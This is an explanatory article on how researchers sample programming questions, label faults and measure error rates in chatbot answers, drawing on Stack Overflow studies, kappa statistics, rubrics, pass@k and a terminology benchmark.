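# Faults in chatbot answers to software engineering questions

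## Programming questions, chatbots and what a good answer contains

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational system built on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to generate more. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, brought such systems into everyday programming. Developers ask them what an error message means or why a piece of code misbehaves, and get fluent text and code within seconds. The answers can be false, rely on commands or software packages that do not exist, describe an outdated version of the software, or add a page of background to a one-line fix. The same chatbot may also answer the same question differently an hour later. Assessing such answers requires some knowledge of what programmers ask and how the systems work.

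### Kinds of question

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of ChatGPT's answers with human ones. It covers three common types of programming question: conceptual, how-to and debugging.

A conceptual question, such as "What is the difference between a process and a thread?", asks for an explanation. The answer consists of definitions and descriptions, and often contains no runnable code. A reader checks it against documentation.

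A how-to question asks for a procedure. *SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How do I undo the most recent local commits in Git?" Git is a program that records successive versions of a project's files, and a commit is one recorded version. The asker had committed the wrong files but had not yet sent the commit to the shared server. A human answerer recommended removing the wrong files with `git rm`, adding the right ones with `git add`, and running `git commit --amend`, which replaces the mistaken commit with a corrected one. ChatGPT recommended `git delete commit`, which fails immediately because Git has no such command.

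A debugging question presents code and a symptom:

```python
def add(item, basket=[]):
    basket.append(item)
    return basket
```

A beginner writes a function `add` that has a list as a default argument. They call `add("apple")`, then `add("pear")`, and ask why the second call returns both fruits. Python creates the default list once, when it defines the function, and reuses it in every later call that doesn't supply a list. The usual fix is to make the default `None` and create a new list inside the function. The beginner can then rerun both calls to see whether the second still returns both fruits. A debugging answer needs a diagnosis as well as a fix, and the diagnosis can be wrong. Kabir and colleagues saw many cases in which ChatGPT worked on one part of the code while the problem was in another.

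### Stack Overflow and the accepted answer

Much of the research uses questions from Stack Overflow, a website launched in 2008 where users post technical questions, answer them, and vote answers up or down. The site is meant for narrow questions about specific problems, and users usually close questions that are broad or invite opinions. Samples from it therefore contain few of the open-ended design questions that people also ask chatbots.

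The person who asked can mark one reply as the accepted answer. According to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, the mark means only that the answer "worked for them personally". Some askers never accept an answer, and others don't move the mark when a better answer arrives. Most sites in the Stack Exchange network pin the accepted answer to the top of the page, but the official FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange lists Stack Overflow as an exception. Researchers use accepted answers as a reference because they are plentiful and somebody has tried them, although each acceptance reflects one person's judgment, based on one machine at one time.

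Stack Overflow's moderators banned users from posting ChatGPT's answers less than a week after the chatbot's release. Spiria's *ChatGPT temporarily banned on Stack Overflow* (2022) reported the ban on 5 December. In their announcement, quoted in Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*, the moderators explained that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* reported that users had posted thousands of these answers, and that recognising a bad one often required a detailed read by someone with expertise, which overwhelmed the volunteers who look after quality. Many of the people posting could not judge the answers themselves.

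The moderators called the ban temporary, but it was still in force when Stack Exchange began testing an "Answer Assistant". DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes the tool, which hides AI-written drafts until community members have verified and edited them. In mid-2023 a large share of the moderators went on strike over a company policy that barred them from using AI-detection tools, and the settlement in August let them remove posts that showed strong signs of being written by AI. More recently, Ma and colleagues built a detector, and moderators took down 47 posts it had flagged.

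The ban also seems to have changed what people wrote. *Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a programming forum on Reddit, before and after the ban. Relative to the forum, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, used more complex language and received more upvotes. Users also posted fewer questions and answers. Human answers from 2023 therefore set a slightly different standard for judging chatbots than those from 2021. New questions on Stack Overflow also fell from more than 100,000 a month in 2022 to a few thousand by early 2026, leaving fewer human answers to compare with chatbot answers about recent software.

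### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the question and the reply so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the reply ends. For a question q, the probability of a reply made up of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is

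P(x₁ … xₙ | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁ … xₙ₋₁).

A hallucination is text stated as fact with no basis in the question, the code or the world. Suppose, for example, that after the word `git` a model gives `reset` a probability of 0.90 and `delete`, which is not a git command, a probability of 0.04 (both figures are invented). In a hundred new chats, about four replies will then contain `git delete`. Each token depends on the ones before it, so once the model has written `git delete`, it will most likely go on to explain what the command does, in the same even tone it would use for a real one.

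The random draw also causes run-to-run variation, where the same chatbot gives different answers to the same question. Developers can reduce it by lowering the temperature setting, which concentrates the draw on the most likely tokens. This makes replies more repeatable but not more accurate, since a model whose most likely token is wrong will repeat the mistake more consistently. Many current models write out their working before the reply, which helps with hard problems, but the working is also sampled text.

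This procedure uses information from the training data and does not look facts up. The training data end at a date called the training cutoff, which Ma and colleagues give as September 2021 for an early ChatGPT model. The Python data library pandas removed its `DataFrame.append` function in version 2.0, released in April 2023. Advice to use that function was sound in 2021 but fails on a current installation, and a model with the 2021 cutoff has no newer advice to draw on. Newer information can reach the model only through the conversation, when the user pastes it in or the chatbot runs a web search.

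After this first training, developers adjust the model with human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, people compare several replies to the same prompt. The developers train a second model to predict those judgments, then tune the chatbot towards replies that the second model scores highly. This shapes the style of replies as well as their content, because a rater who doesn't know whether a command exists can still see that a reply is polite and well organised, and will reward that. In their summary of earlier studies, Ma and colleagues list thoroughness, formal and well-structured language, and verbosity among the typical traits of AI answers. Preference training is a likely source of all these traits, though the list alone does not establish that.

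### Chatbots and coding agents

A coding agent is a system built on a language model that can also read files, run code and act on the results. A chatbot answers the fruit basket question with an explanation and a corrected function. An agent can open the file, call the function twice, see that the second result also contains the first fruit, edit the code and repeat the calls. If an agent had tried `git delete commit`, Git would have returned an error because no such command exists, and the agent could have looked for another.

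Models working in this way now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That ability is poor evidence about the quality of a chat reply, because an agent succeeds partly by meeting errors and correcting them, while a chat reply is usually text that nobody has run. Several chatbots can search the web or run a short program before they answer, so any assessment should record which tools the system had and whether it used them. Execution also has limits, because an explanation of threads contains nothing to run, and an agent's final summary of its own work is sampled text like any other.

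### How many developers ask AI

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that, when asked where they look for answers, 83% of 16,664 respondents chose searching online and 70% chose asking AI. The AI option read "Ask an AI agent", so the 70% includes both people who ask a chatbot and people who ask a coding agent.

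Stack Overflow also published separate figures for coding agents (66%) and chatbots (63%), but it is unclear whether these are shares of AI users or of all respondents. The announcement describes them as shares of AI users. However, respondents could also tick "I don't use AI tools" under the same question, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), so the percentages may cover everyone who answered it. In either case, more than half of the respondents use chatbots at work. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents use at least one AI tool. If 63% of those people use chatbots, that is about 52% of all respondents, while if the 63% already covers all respondents, it is about 76% of the AI users.

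Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, as Our World in Data notes. This favours people who visit the site often, so the respondents are not a random sample of the world's developers. Use of coding agents has also grown quickly. Daily use at work was still limited in the 2025 survey, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

Many people still use these tools to answer questions. Ardan Labs reports that 59.4% use them for straightforward technical questions and 63.8% for debugging, troubleshooting or refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). In a smaller survey about learning, reported in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), only 1% used AI by itself, while 58% combined it with technical documentation and 50% with Stack Overflow. Experienced developers still went to the documentation first.

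### What a good answer contains

A good answer is correct, which means that its statements are true and that it addresses the question asked. Kabir and colleagues describe a user who asked how to use public and private access modifiers, the keywords that control which parts of a program can access a piece of data. ChatGPT instead explained the benefits of encapsulation, the design principle behind them. Kabir and colleagues found some kind of incorrect information in 52% of the answers they examined, all from the free ChatGPT of 2023.

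A good answer is also complete. Kabir and colleagues count an answer as comprehensive if it addresses every part of the question and provides a whole solution. In the fruit basket example, a complete answer explains why the list is shared and gives code that avoids the sharing.

A good answer is also concise. Researchers who grade chatbot answers mark down sentences that repeat the question or another part of the answer, fall outside the question's scope, or aren't needed to understand the solution. They have also measured agreement with the accepted answer, but an answer can differ from it without being wrong. For the Git question, `git reset --soft HEAD~1` also undoes the last commit and keeps the changes, though it looks nothing like the human answer above.

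Their scheme does not include honesty about what is not known, but a good answer also needs it. Programmers often leave out the version of a library or the full text of an error. In a good reply, the chatbot states which version it is assuming or asks for the missing detail. A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is no substitute, because it does not tell the reader which sentence to check.

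Answers have to balance completeness against concision, and the right balance depends on who is reading. The human answer to the Git question ends with a warning to amend a commit only before sending it to the server. The asker had already said that the commit was still local, so they did not need the warning. But a Stack Overflow page also serves people who find it later through a search engine, and some of them will have already sent their commits. A chatbot usually writes for a single reader whose circumstances are in the question, so it has less reason to cover cases that do not apply.

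## Sampling questions and labelling the faults in the answers

To find out how often chatbots give good answers in this sense, researchers need a sample of questions, a list of possible faults, and people who apply the list consistently. Kabir and colleagues describe their procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it. They tested ChatGPT running on the GPT-3.5 model, but the procedure would work with any chatbot.

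### Choosing the questions

Kabir and colleagues started with a public copy of Stack Overflow's data from March 2023 and kept only questions with an accepted answer. They then used stratified sampling, dividing the questions into groups and drawing a set number from each. They grouped the questions by popularity, taking the top 10%, the middle and the bottom 10% by page views, and by whether they were posted before or after ChatGPT's release.

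They also wanted equal numbers of conceptual, how-to and debugging questions, so they trained a program to predict a question's type from its title. It was right 78% of the time, so they checked the type of every sampled question by hand and discarded the misclassified ones, which left 517.

| Property | Group | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Conceptual | 175 |
| | How-to | 170 |
| | Debugging | 172 |
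| Popularity | Most viewed 10% (mean 28,750 views) | 179 |
| | Middle (mean 905 views) | 165 |
| | Least viewed 10% (mean 42 views) | 173 |
| Date | Before ChatGPT's release | 266 |
| | After ChatGPT's release | 251 |

Equal groups make it easy to compare, say, popular questions with obscure ones, but they do not reflect how often each kind of question comes up. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead sampled each type of question in proportion to its share. They studied questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design digital circuits. About half of their 6,246 questions were about debugging, compared with a third of the 517. They used a language model to sort the questions by type, and its category was correct for 94% of the 363 that people checked.

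The number 363 comes from a standard formula for sample size:

n₀ = z²p(1 − p) / e²

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the expected share of answers with the fault (0.5 is the most cautious choice), and e is the margin of error. A margin of 5 percentage points requires 385 questions, and correcting for drawing from only 6,246 reduces this to 363. By the same formula, a sample of 517 has a margin of about 4.3 points. The margin covers only random sampling error, not labelling mistakes or differences between the sample and the questions people actually ask chatbots.

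For each question, Kabir and colleagues combined the title, body and tags into one prompt, pasted it into ChatGPT and saved the first reply.

### Building the codebook

A codebook is a list of labels, or codes, with a definition for each. Kabir and colleagues developed theirs from the answers. Two authors separately labelled five answers, sentence by sentence, and then compared their labels. They settled on four themes (correctness, consistency, comprehensiveness and conciseness) and, with a third author, divided these into 24 codes.

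The two then labelled 20 more answers independently and often disagreed. They went through the conflicts, merged or deleted overlapping codes, tightened vague definitions and added some new codes, which left 21 codes. After relabelling ten of the same answers and settling a dispute over two correctness codes, they had 19. A final trial on 20 new answers produced few disagreements, so they divided the remaining answers between them. The labelling took about 216 person-hours, or 25 minutes per answer.

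Their paper names 18 of the 19 codes, if "code error" counts as a code alongside its four sub-types. In the table below, an API is the set of functions that a piece of software offers to other programs.

| Theme | Code | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Factual error | A false or invented statement about existing knowledge, such as what a function does |
| | Conceptual error | A failure to understand the question |
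| | Terminological error | A wrong or misapplied term, such as the heading "perl" above Python code |
| | Code error, with four sub-types: syntax; wrong logic; wrong API, library or function; incomplete code | Code that does not work or does not produce the desired result |
| Consistency | Factual, conceptual, terminological or coding inconsistency; different number of solutions | A difference from the accepted answer, whether or not it is an error |
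| Conciseness | Redundant | A sentence that repeats the question or another part of the answer |
| | Irrelevant | A sentence outside the scope of the question |
| | Excess | A sentence that the reader does not need in order to understand the answer |
| Comprehensiveness | Comprehensive; not comprehensive | Whether the whole answer covers every part of the question and gives a complete solution |

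### Measuring agreement between labellers

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of sentences to which two people give the same label. This percentage can be misleading when a label is rare. Two people who hardly ever label a sentence irrelevant will agree on nearly every sentence, even if they never mark the same sentence as irrelevant. Fleiss's kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, corrects for agreement expected by chance.

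Suppose that n people label N items, and that nᵢⱼ of them put item i in category j. The share of pairs of labellers who agree on item i is

Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The average of this over all items is the observed agreement, P̄. If pⱼ is the share of all labels that fall in category j, the agreement expected by chance is Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ². Kappa is then

κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people decide whether each of 100 sentences is redundant. Both say yes to 10, both say no to 80, and they disagree on the other 10, with each person saying yes to five of them. They agree on 90% of the sentences, but chance alone would produce 74.5% agreement, so kappa is 0.61. If both say yes to only one sentence and no to 89, they still agree on 90%, but kappa falls to 0.11. *Counting on Consensus*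 (2026), a guide to agreement measures, warns that kappa is sensitive to uneven categories in this way.

Kabir and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.45 between their two labellers in the first trial, 0.79 after revising the codes and 0.83 in the final trial. The labellers had just discussed the answers used for the 0.79, so memory probably helped them agree. The 0.83 is better evidence because the answers were new. On a popular scale from 1977, any kappa above 0.80 counts as almost perfect, but the scale's creators chose the cut-offs by personal judgment.

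Kabir and colleagues chose Fleiss's kappa because their labels overlap, which they say rules out Cohen's kappa, an older measure for two labellers. Fleiss's kappa allows for more labellers, but it also assumes that each person puts each item in exactly one category, so it does not solve the problem of overlapping labels. They give a single overall score and do not explain how they handled the overlap.

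One solution is to treat each code as a separate yes-or-no decision. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) did this for three judges who sorted 249 failed coding submissions into six overlapping categories. Kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.88 across the categories, and the low values show which ones the judges found hard to apply. Another solution is the generalised kappa in *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), which produces one score for overlapping labels. It gives agreement on leaving out a code the same weight as agreement on applying it. A single score can hide one badly defined code among many clear ones, so separate scores are more useful to anyone who wants to reuse the codebook.

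The two authors divided up the remaining answers, so more than 90% of the 517 had only one labeller. The kappa of 0.83 measures the authors' agreement on just 20 answers, and readers have to assume that they were equally consistent on the rest.

### Reading the headline results

Of ChatGPT's 517 answers, 52% contained incorrect information, 78% were inconsistent with the human answer, 35% were not comprehensive and 77% were not concise.

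The 52% figure is the share of answers with at least one error. An answer with a single wrong sentence counts the same as one that is wrong throughout, and Kabir and colleagues found both. If each sentence independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, a 15-sentence answer would have a 54% chance of containing an error, even though 95% of its sentences would be right on average, and a longer answer would have a higher chance. The percentage therefore does not show how many answers would have left the asker with a broken program.

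"Incorrect information" also includes conceptual errors, so an answer that contains only true statements, such as ChatGPT's explanation of encapsulation, can still count as incorrect.

The four percentages add up to 242% because an answer can have more than one fault. Since 52% of the answers were incorrect and 78% were inconsistent with the human answer, at least 30% must have been both. Similarly, at least 55% must have been both inconsistent and not concise. The 78% includes correct answers that differ from the accepted one.

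The overall error rate of 52% also depends on the equal size of the groups. ChatGPT made errors on 45% of the most viewed questions, 54% of those in the middle and 58% of the least viewed. If each question were weighted by its page views, the most viewed group would have 97% of the weight and the overall rate would fall to about 45%. Page views are only a rough guide to what people ask a chatbot.

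### Comparison with human answers

Kabir and colleagues describe labels only for ChatGPT's answers. They used the accepted answers as a reference and did not check them for the same faults, so there is no human error rate to compare with the 52%. Under the same rule, some accepted answers would probably count as incorrect, and others as incomplete. Kabir and colleagues did compare the length of human and chatbot answers, and had 12 programmers rate both kinds, but neither comparison gives a human error rate.

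Other researchers have judged both human and chatbot answers. *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI* (2023) had judges compare Stack Overflow answers with ChatGPT's on the same aspects, and the human answers scored 10% higher overall. Hu and colleagues asked 19 engineers whether each answer was redundant or verbose. The engineers marked 4.4% of the accepted human answers as redundant and 5.8% as verbose, against well over half of the answers from four models of 2026. The low rates for human answers suggest that experts do not find fault with every answer. However, the questionnaire showed which answers came from people and which from models, which may have widened the gap. A study that labels both kinds could easily improve on this by hiding the source.

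### Other limits of the design

Kabir and colleagues used each question as written and judged only the first reply. In practice, a user can paste an error message back into the chat and ask for another attempt. The researchers left out such follow-ups because each question would have needed its own, and further replies might not have been better.

They also put each question to ChatGPT only once. Since its replies vary, a second run would have changed some of the labels. Five runs per question would have taken about five times as much labelling, or more than 1,000 person-hours. Random errors in opposite directions can cancel out across 517 answers, so the overall rate is fairly stable. The label on any one answer is a less reliable measure of how well ChatGPT could answer that question.

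GPT-4, a stronger model, was already available to paying users. To check whether it would do better, Kabir and colleagues gave it 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly. It answered 6 correctly and 15 (71%) incorrectly. Because the sample included only questions that GPT-3.5 had failed, 71% is not an estimate of GPT-4's overall error rate. The result also doesn't show how much better GPT-4 was, since GPT-3.5 might have answered some of the 21 correctly on a second attempt, and GPT-4 might have failed on questions that GPT-3.5 got right. A fair comparison would run both models several times on the same random sample of questions.

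### Three ways of judging an answer

Labellers also need a way to decide whether an answer is right. Kabir and colleagues compared each reply with the accepted answer and consulted documentation, tutorials and blog posts. Other researchers run the code or mark answers against a rubric, which lists the points an answer should contain.

An example from Kabir and colleagues shows how the results can differ. A beginner's C++ program stores values in an array of ten places, numbered 0 to 9. It should stop when the user enters a number outside this range, but it crashes. The check before the array reads:

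```cpp
if (i >= 0 || i < 10)
```

The symbol `||` means "or". Every number is either at least 0 or less than 10, so the check lets all of them through. The human answer replaced `||` with `&&`, which means "and". The ChatGPT answer instead placed the fault in a later check, `i < 0 || i >= 10`, which was meant to end the program and was already correct. It changed the "or" in that check to "and", although it also described the new condition as "not possible". No number is both below 0 and at least 10, so the program would never reach its exit.

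**Comparison with the accepted answer** exposes ChatGPT's error immediately, because the two answers place the fault on different lines. It works for explanations as well as code. However, a difference is not always an error. Hu and colleagues found that 49.0% of the model answers in their study did not fully cover the accepted answer, but they warn against reading this as a failure rate, since several solutions may be valid. Comparison would also penalise a chatbot for giving the current method when the accepted answer is outdated and recommends `DataFrame.append`.

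Accepted answers are not always the best ones. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), human evaluators read short questions with two answers each and chose the better answer. Their choice matched Stack Overflow's accepted answer 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The evaluators saw only the text, so some of the disagreements may be their mistakes.

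Automatic comparison makes matters worse because common scores measure how much wording or code two answers share. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that such scores can penalise correct solutions that look different and can fail to detect functions that do not exist. In the earlier Git question, the human answer used `git commit --amend`. If similarity is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in both commands, the invented `git delete commit` scores 2/4, or 0.50, while the working alternative `git reset --soft HEAD~1` scores only 1/6, or 0.17.

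**Marking against a rubric.** An answer marked against a rubric can use any wording and any valid solution. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) has rubrics for 15 questions about code in public projects. One question is whether it matters if a C++ program looks up an entry in a table with `at` or with square brackets. Both return the stored value, but square brackets add a new entry when the key is missing, so a function that must not change the table cannot use them. An answer earns 2 points for recognising that there is a difference, 3 for the treatment of missing keys, and 2 for the rule about functions that must not change the table. It loses 1 point if it does not mention that missing keys cannot occur in this particular program, and 2 if it implies that they can. The second penalty is larger because, as a general rule in these rubrics, a false statement loses more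 points than an omission.

Three of the authors marked all the replies, with almost perfect agreement (0.991 on a scale where 1 is perfect). A language model doing the same job reached only 0.709. Hu and colleagues had better results with an automatic judge, whose scores for 40 answers agreed closely with people's, but it scored general quality on a five-point scale rather than checking a list of specific facts. A model's performance as a judge in one study is therefore a poor predictor of its performance in another.

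Awarding partial marks also gives a different result from counting any answer with an error as incorrect. Grok 4, the best of the 20 models that Mohammed and colleagues tested, earned 69% of the available points, but in those same replies it answered only 2 of the 15 questions (13%) completely correctly in all three runs.

The drawback is that each rubric took about 12 person-hours to write, so the 15 took about 180, not far short of the 216 that Kabir and colleagues spent labelling 517 answers. Once written, a rubric can be used for any number of models, and Mohammed and colleagues used theirs for 900 replies. An answer may lose no marks for an error that they did not foresee, but they reduced this risk by revising the rubrics after reading a sample of replies.

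A computer can run the code from thousands of answers, and the wording of the answers does not affect the results. Running the code reveals misspelt commands, missing functions and features that the installed version no longer has. Wrong logic is harder to detect. ChatGPT's version of the C++ program compiles, and it behaves normally if the user enters 3. Only a test with a number such as 12 reveals that the program still writes outside the array and does not exit.

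Researchers often report the results as pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k answers passes every test. If c out of n generated answers pass, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. The researchers average this over all the questions. Suppose 3 out of 10 answers pass. Then pass@1 is 30%, but pass@5 is 92%. Someone who reads a single reply needs the figure for pass@1.

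Tests do not check the explanation. A chatbot could give the right code for the fruit basket function but falsely claim that Python functions always remember their variables, and the answer would still pass. Hu and colleagues chose not to run the code in their study because many of the answers, including human ones, were fragments or reasoning that did not form a complete design.

The methods work well together. Before writing each rubric, Mohammed and colleagues built a small program that demonstrated the correct answer, so that their marks did not depend on opinion. For a debugging question, an assessor could run the original code to reproduce the fault, run the suggested fix, and then check the explanation against a short rubric. The accepted answer can suggest what to put in the rubric, but other answers can also earn full marks.

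### Where the classifications disagree

Studies also define the same labels differently. Kabir and colleagues call a sentence redundant if it repeats something. Hu and colleagues also call an answer redundant if it offers several alternative solutions. Kabir and colleagues record extra solutions as an inconsistency with the human answer, whereas Hu and colleagues count an answer as consistent if it covers the core of the accepted answer, even if it includes extra material. This is one reason why the 78% in one study and the 49.0% in the other do not show that chatbots became more consistent with human answers.

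"Hallucination" is the most confusing label. Gao and colleagues, who reviewed 60 papers, define a code hallucination as output that looks plausible but relies on elements that are fabricated, nonexistent or unsupported by the context. They distinguish this from a mistake, such as a spelling error or wrong logic. By this definition, `git delete commit` is a hallucination and ChatGPT's change to the C++ program is a mistake.

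However, their list of hallucination types is broader than their definition. It includes `np.linear_regression`, a function that does not exist in the Python library NumPy, but also a program that uses bubble sort when the user asked for merge sort. Both are real sorting methods, so the program contains nothing invented, but it does not follow the request. The C++ change would count as a hallucination on the same grounds, although wrong logic appears under mistakes elsewhere in the review.

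Mohammed and colleagues define hallucination more broadly, as any "incorrect or fabricated information". By this definition, their 20 models hallucinated on an average of 58.3% of the questions. This figure is closer in meaning to the 52% of answers with incorrect information in Kabir and colleagues' study than to the rate at which models invent functions, though readers could easily mistake it for the latter. The two studies used different questions and models.

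Kabir and colleagues separate hallucinations from conceptual errors, which they attribute to a failure to understand programming concepts, and say that methods for reducing hallucination may not help with these errors. But their category of factual errors includes invented links and false claims about real functions, so it does not give a separate rate for invented content.

The narrow meaning is more useful to someone checking an answer. A reader can detect an invented function by looking up whether it exists, but has to work through the logic or run a test to detect a wrong condition in otherwise valid code. If a single figure covers both faults, the reader cannot tell which check would have helped.

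Some cases are still hard to classify. Gao and colleagues treat `pritn("Hello")` as a mistake, because it misspells `print`, and a call to a non-existent `calculateSquareRoot()` as a hallucination. Python stops with the same type of error in both cases, because neither name exists. Gao and colleagues also associate hallucination with high model confidence, but a labeller sees only the text. Functions that have been removed, such as `DataFrame.append`, are also borderline. Labellers need a written rule for misspellings and removed functions before they start counting, or two people using the same definition will report different rates.

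## Checking whether an answer is correct

Kabir and colleagues counted an answer as incorrect if it contained at least one conceptual, factual, code or terminological error. Each type needs a different check. A reader can look up a fact or run a piece of code, but neither check shows whether the chatbot answered the right question.

### How common each type of error was

Conceptual errors were the most common at 54%, followed by factual errors (36%), code errors (28%) and terminological errors (12%). The paper does not state what these are percentages of, but they must be percentages of the incorrect answers, because only 52% of all 517 answers contained any error. They add up to 130% because some answers had more than one type of error.

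The numbers of answers below are estimates from the rounded percentages.

| Type of error | Share of incorrect answers | Number of answers | Share of all 517 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 54% | about 145 | 28% |
| Factual | 36% | about 97 | 19% |
| Code | 28% | about 75 | 15% |
| Terminological | 12% | about 32 | 6% |

ChatGPT made errors on 55% of debugging questions, 53% of how-to questions and 52% of conceptual questions, and these differences were not statistically significant. Conceptual errors also occur in answers to debugging questions.

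### Conceptual errors

One Stack Overflow user wrote that a website's file upload area was not working, and included the page's HTML and JavaScript. The user meant that the upload control did not appear on the page, but ChatGPT treated the question as being about transferring a file. It suggested setting the file path, locating the file on the computer, and checking the browser's restrictions on requests to other websites. The human answer recommended adding a suitable `id` to the file input in the HTML.

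A simplified page, written for illustration, shows why a missing `id` matters:

```html
<input type="file" hidden>
<script>
  document.getElementById("upload").hidden = false;
</script>
```

The page hides the upload control until the script reveals it. The script looks for an element with the id `upload`, but the control has no id, so the search finds nothing and the line fails. Changing the first line to `<input type="file" id="upload" hidden>` makes the control appear.

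Every statement in ChatGPT's advice could be true and the control would still be missing, so checking each one against documentation would not expose the error. A reader has to check whether the suggested steps could change the symptom.

Kabir and colleagues attribute most conceptual errors to ChatGPT's poor grasp of programming concepts. They also found cases where it picked up only part of a question. For example, a Java user who asked how the `public`, `private` and `protected` keywords differ received long definitions of encapsulation and inheritance but no comparison. The researchers inferred these explanations from the text of the answers and did not examine how the model processed the questions.

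### Factual errors

Another user asked which of three JavaScript checks best shows whether a variable exists. ChatGPT's answer correctly excluded zero from the values that pass the simplest check, `if (elem)`. The next sentence wrongly stated that the check also succeeds when the variable is an empty string, zero, `null` or `undefined`. JavaScript treats all four values as false, so the check fails for each of them. Kabir and colleagues print this reply as an example of verbosity, but it also shows that a factual error can appear among correct statements.

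Running `if (0) { console.log("yes"); }` prints nothing, which shows that ChatGPT's description is wrong. If a programmer trusted that description and used `if (elem)` with a variable that can legitimately be zero, their program would treat zero as a missing value.

The C++ answer discussed earlier also contains a false statement of this kind. ChatGPT wrote that when the user enters 10, the conditions `i < 0` and `i >= 10` are both true. Substituting 10 for `i` is enough to show that the first condition is false.

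### Code errors

Kabir and colleagues divide code errors into wrong logic (48%), wrong use of an API, library or function (39%), incomplete code (11%) and wrong syntax (2%). These percentages seem to be shares of all the code errors recorded, not of answers, because they add up to 100% even though Kabir and colleagues note that some code had several of these faults.

Later, the paper describes the same figures as shares of all ChatGPT's code examples, of which 98% had correct syntax and 48% had wrong logic. The figures make more sense as a breakdown of the errors. About 75 answers had a code error of any kind, so if 48% of the answers with code had wrong logic, at most about 156 of the 517 answers could have contained code. Yet 342 of the questions were how-to or debugging questions.

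Syntax errors are the easiest to detect, because the computer refuses to run the code. They were also the rarest, so code that runs has passed only a weak test. Wrong logic often appears only with particular inputs or after several steps. In one of ChatGPT's examples, a loop kept decreasing a variable until the program divided by zero. A short program written for illustration has the same fault:

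```python
n = 3
for step in range(5):
    n = n - 1
    print(100 / n)
```

The code prints 50.0 and 100.0, then stops with an error on the third pass, when `n` reaches zero. Someone who read only the first two results would think it worked.

Kabir and colleagues suspect that such errors arise because the model generates code token by token without seeing what the code will do.

### Terminological errors

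Wrong terms were the least common type of error in ChatGPT's answers, and some do little harm. For example, Python code still works under a heading that reads "perl". Others affect what a programmer does next. Verification means checking whether a product meets its specification, while validation means checking whether it meets the user's needs, so a team that confuses them may run the wrong tests.

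Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested whether models can tell correct definitions from altered ones. They altered 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary, deleting a phrase in 2,678 of them and replacing words with related ones in the other 1,940. For example, the standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets "the structure of a neural network" and how the network is trained. The altered version leaves out "of a neural network".

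Ejaz and colleagues asked five models whether each definition was correct. They tested one of the models both with and without its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before replying. They expected the models to recognise nearly all the correct definitions and to miss many of the alterations, but most of the results were the opposite.

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Altered definitions rejected | Average of the two |
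|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano, without reasoning | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56% |

A program that rejected every definition would score 0% and 100%, for an average of 50%, so the high rejection rates in the third column are less impressive than they look.

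This matters to anyone who asks a chatbot to check a statement. Suppose that half of a set of definitions are correct and half are altered, and that GPT-5.2 with reasoning rejects one. The chance that the definition really is altered is

96.1 / (96.1 + 66.8) = 59%,

where 66.8 is the percentage of correct definitions that the model rejects. That is only slightly better than the 50% before asking. Acceptance is more informative: if the model accepts a definition, the chance that it is correct is 33.2 / (33.2 + 3.9), or 89%.

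Ejaz and colleagues also read 200 explanations from each model setting. Most models usually justified rejecting a correct definition by citing a fault that didn't exist. GPT-5.2 with reasoning more often made an accurate criticism but applied too strict a standard. Claude Opus 4.6 tended instead to accept incorrect definitions, often after noticing that something was missing.

Some of the altered definitions are arguably still acceptable. For example, the standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive "until a failure occurs in a primary element". The altered version omits "in a primary element". GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted it and supplied the missing detail in its explanation, as a knowledgeable person might. Ejaz and colleagues count this answer as an error.

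The prompt may also have contributed to the rejections, because the version printed in the paper has a space for the definition but no separate space for the term. If the models did not see the term, they had to guess what the text was meant to define. The experiment used only one wording, so the results do not show how much the prompt mattered. It also tested only whether models could judge definitions, and a model that rejects a term's official definition might still use the term correctly in an answer.

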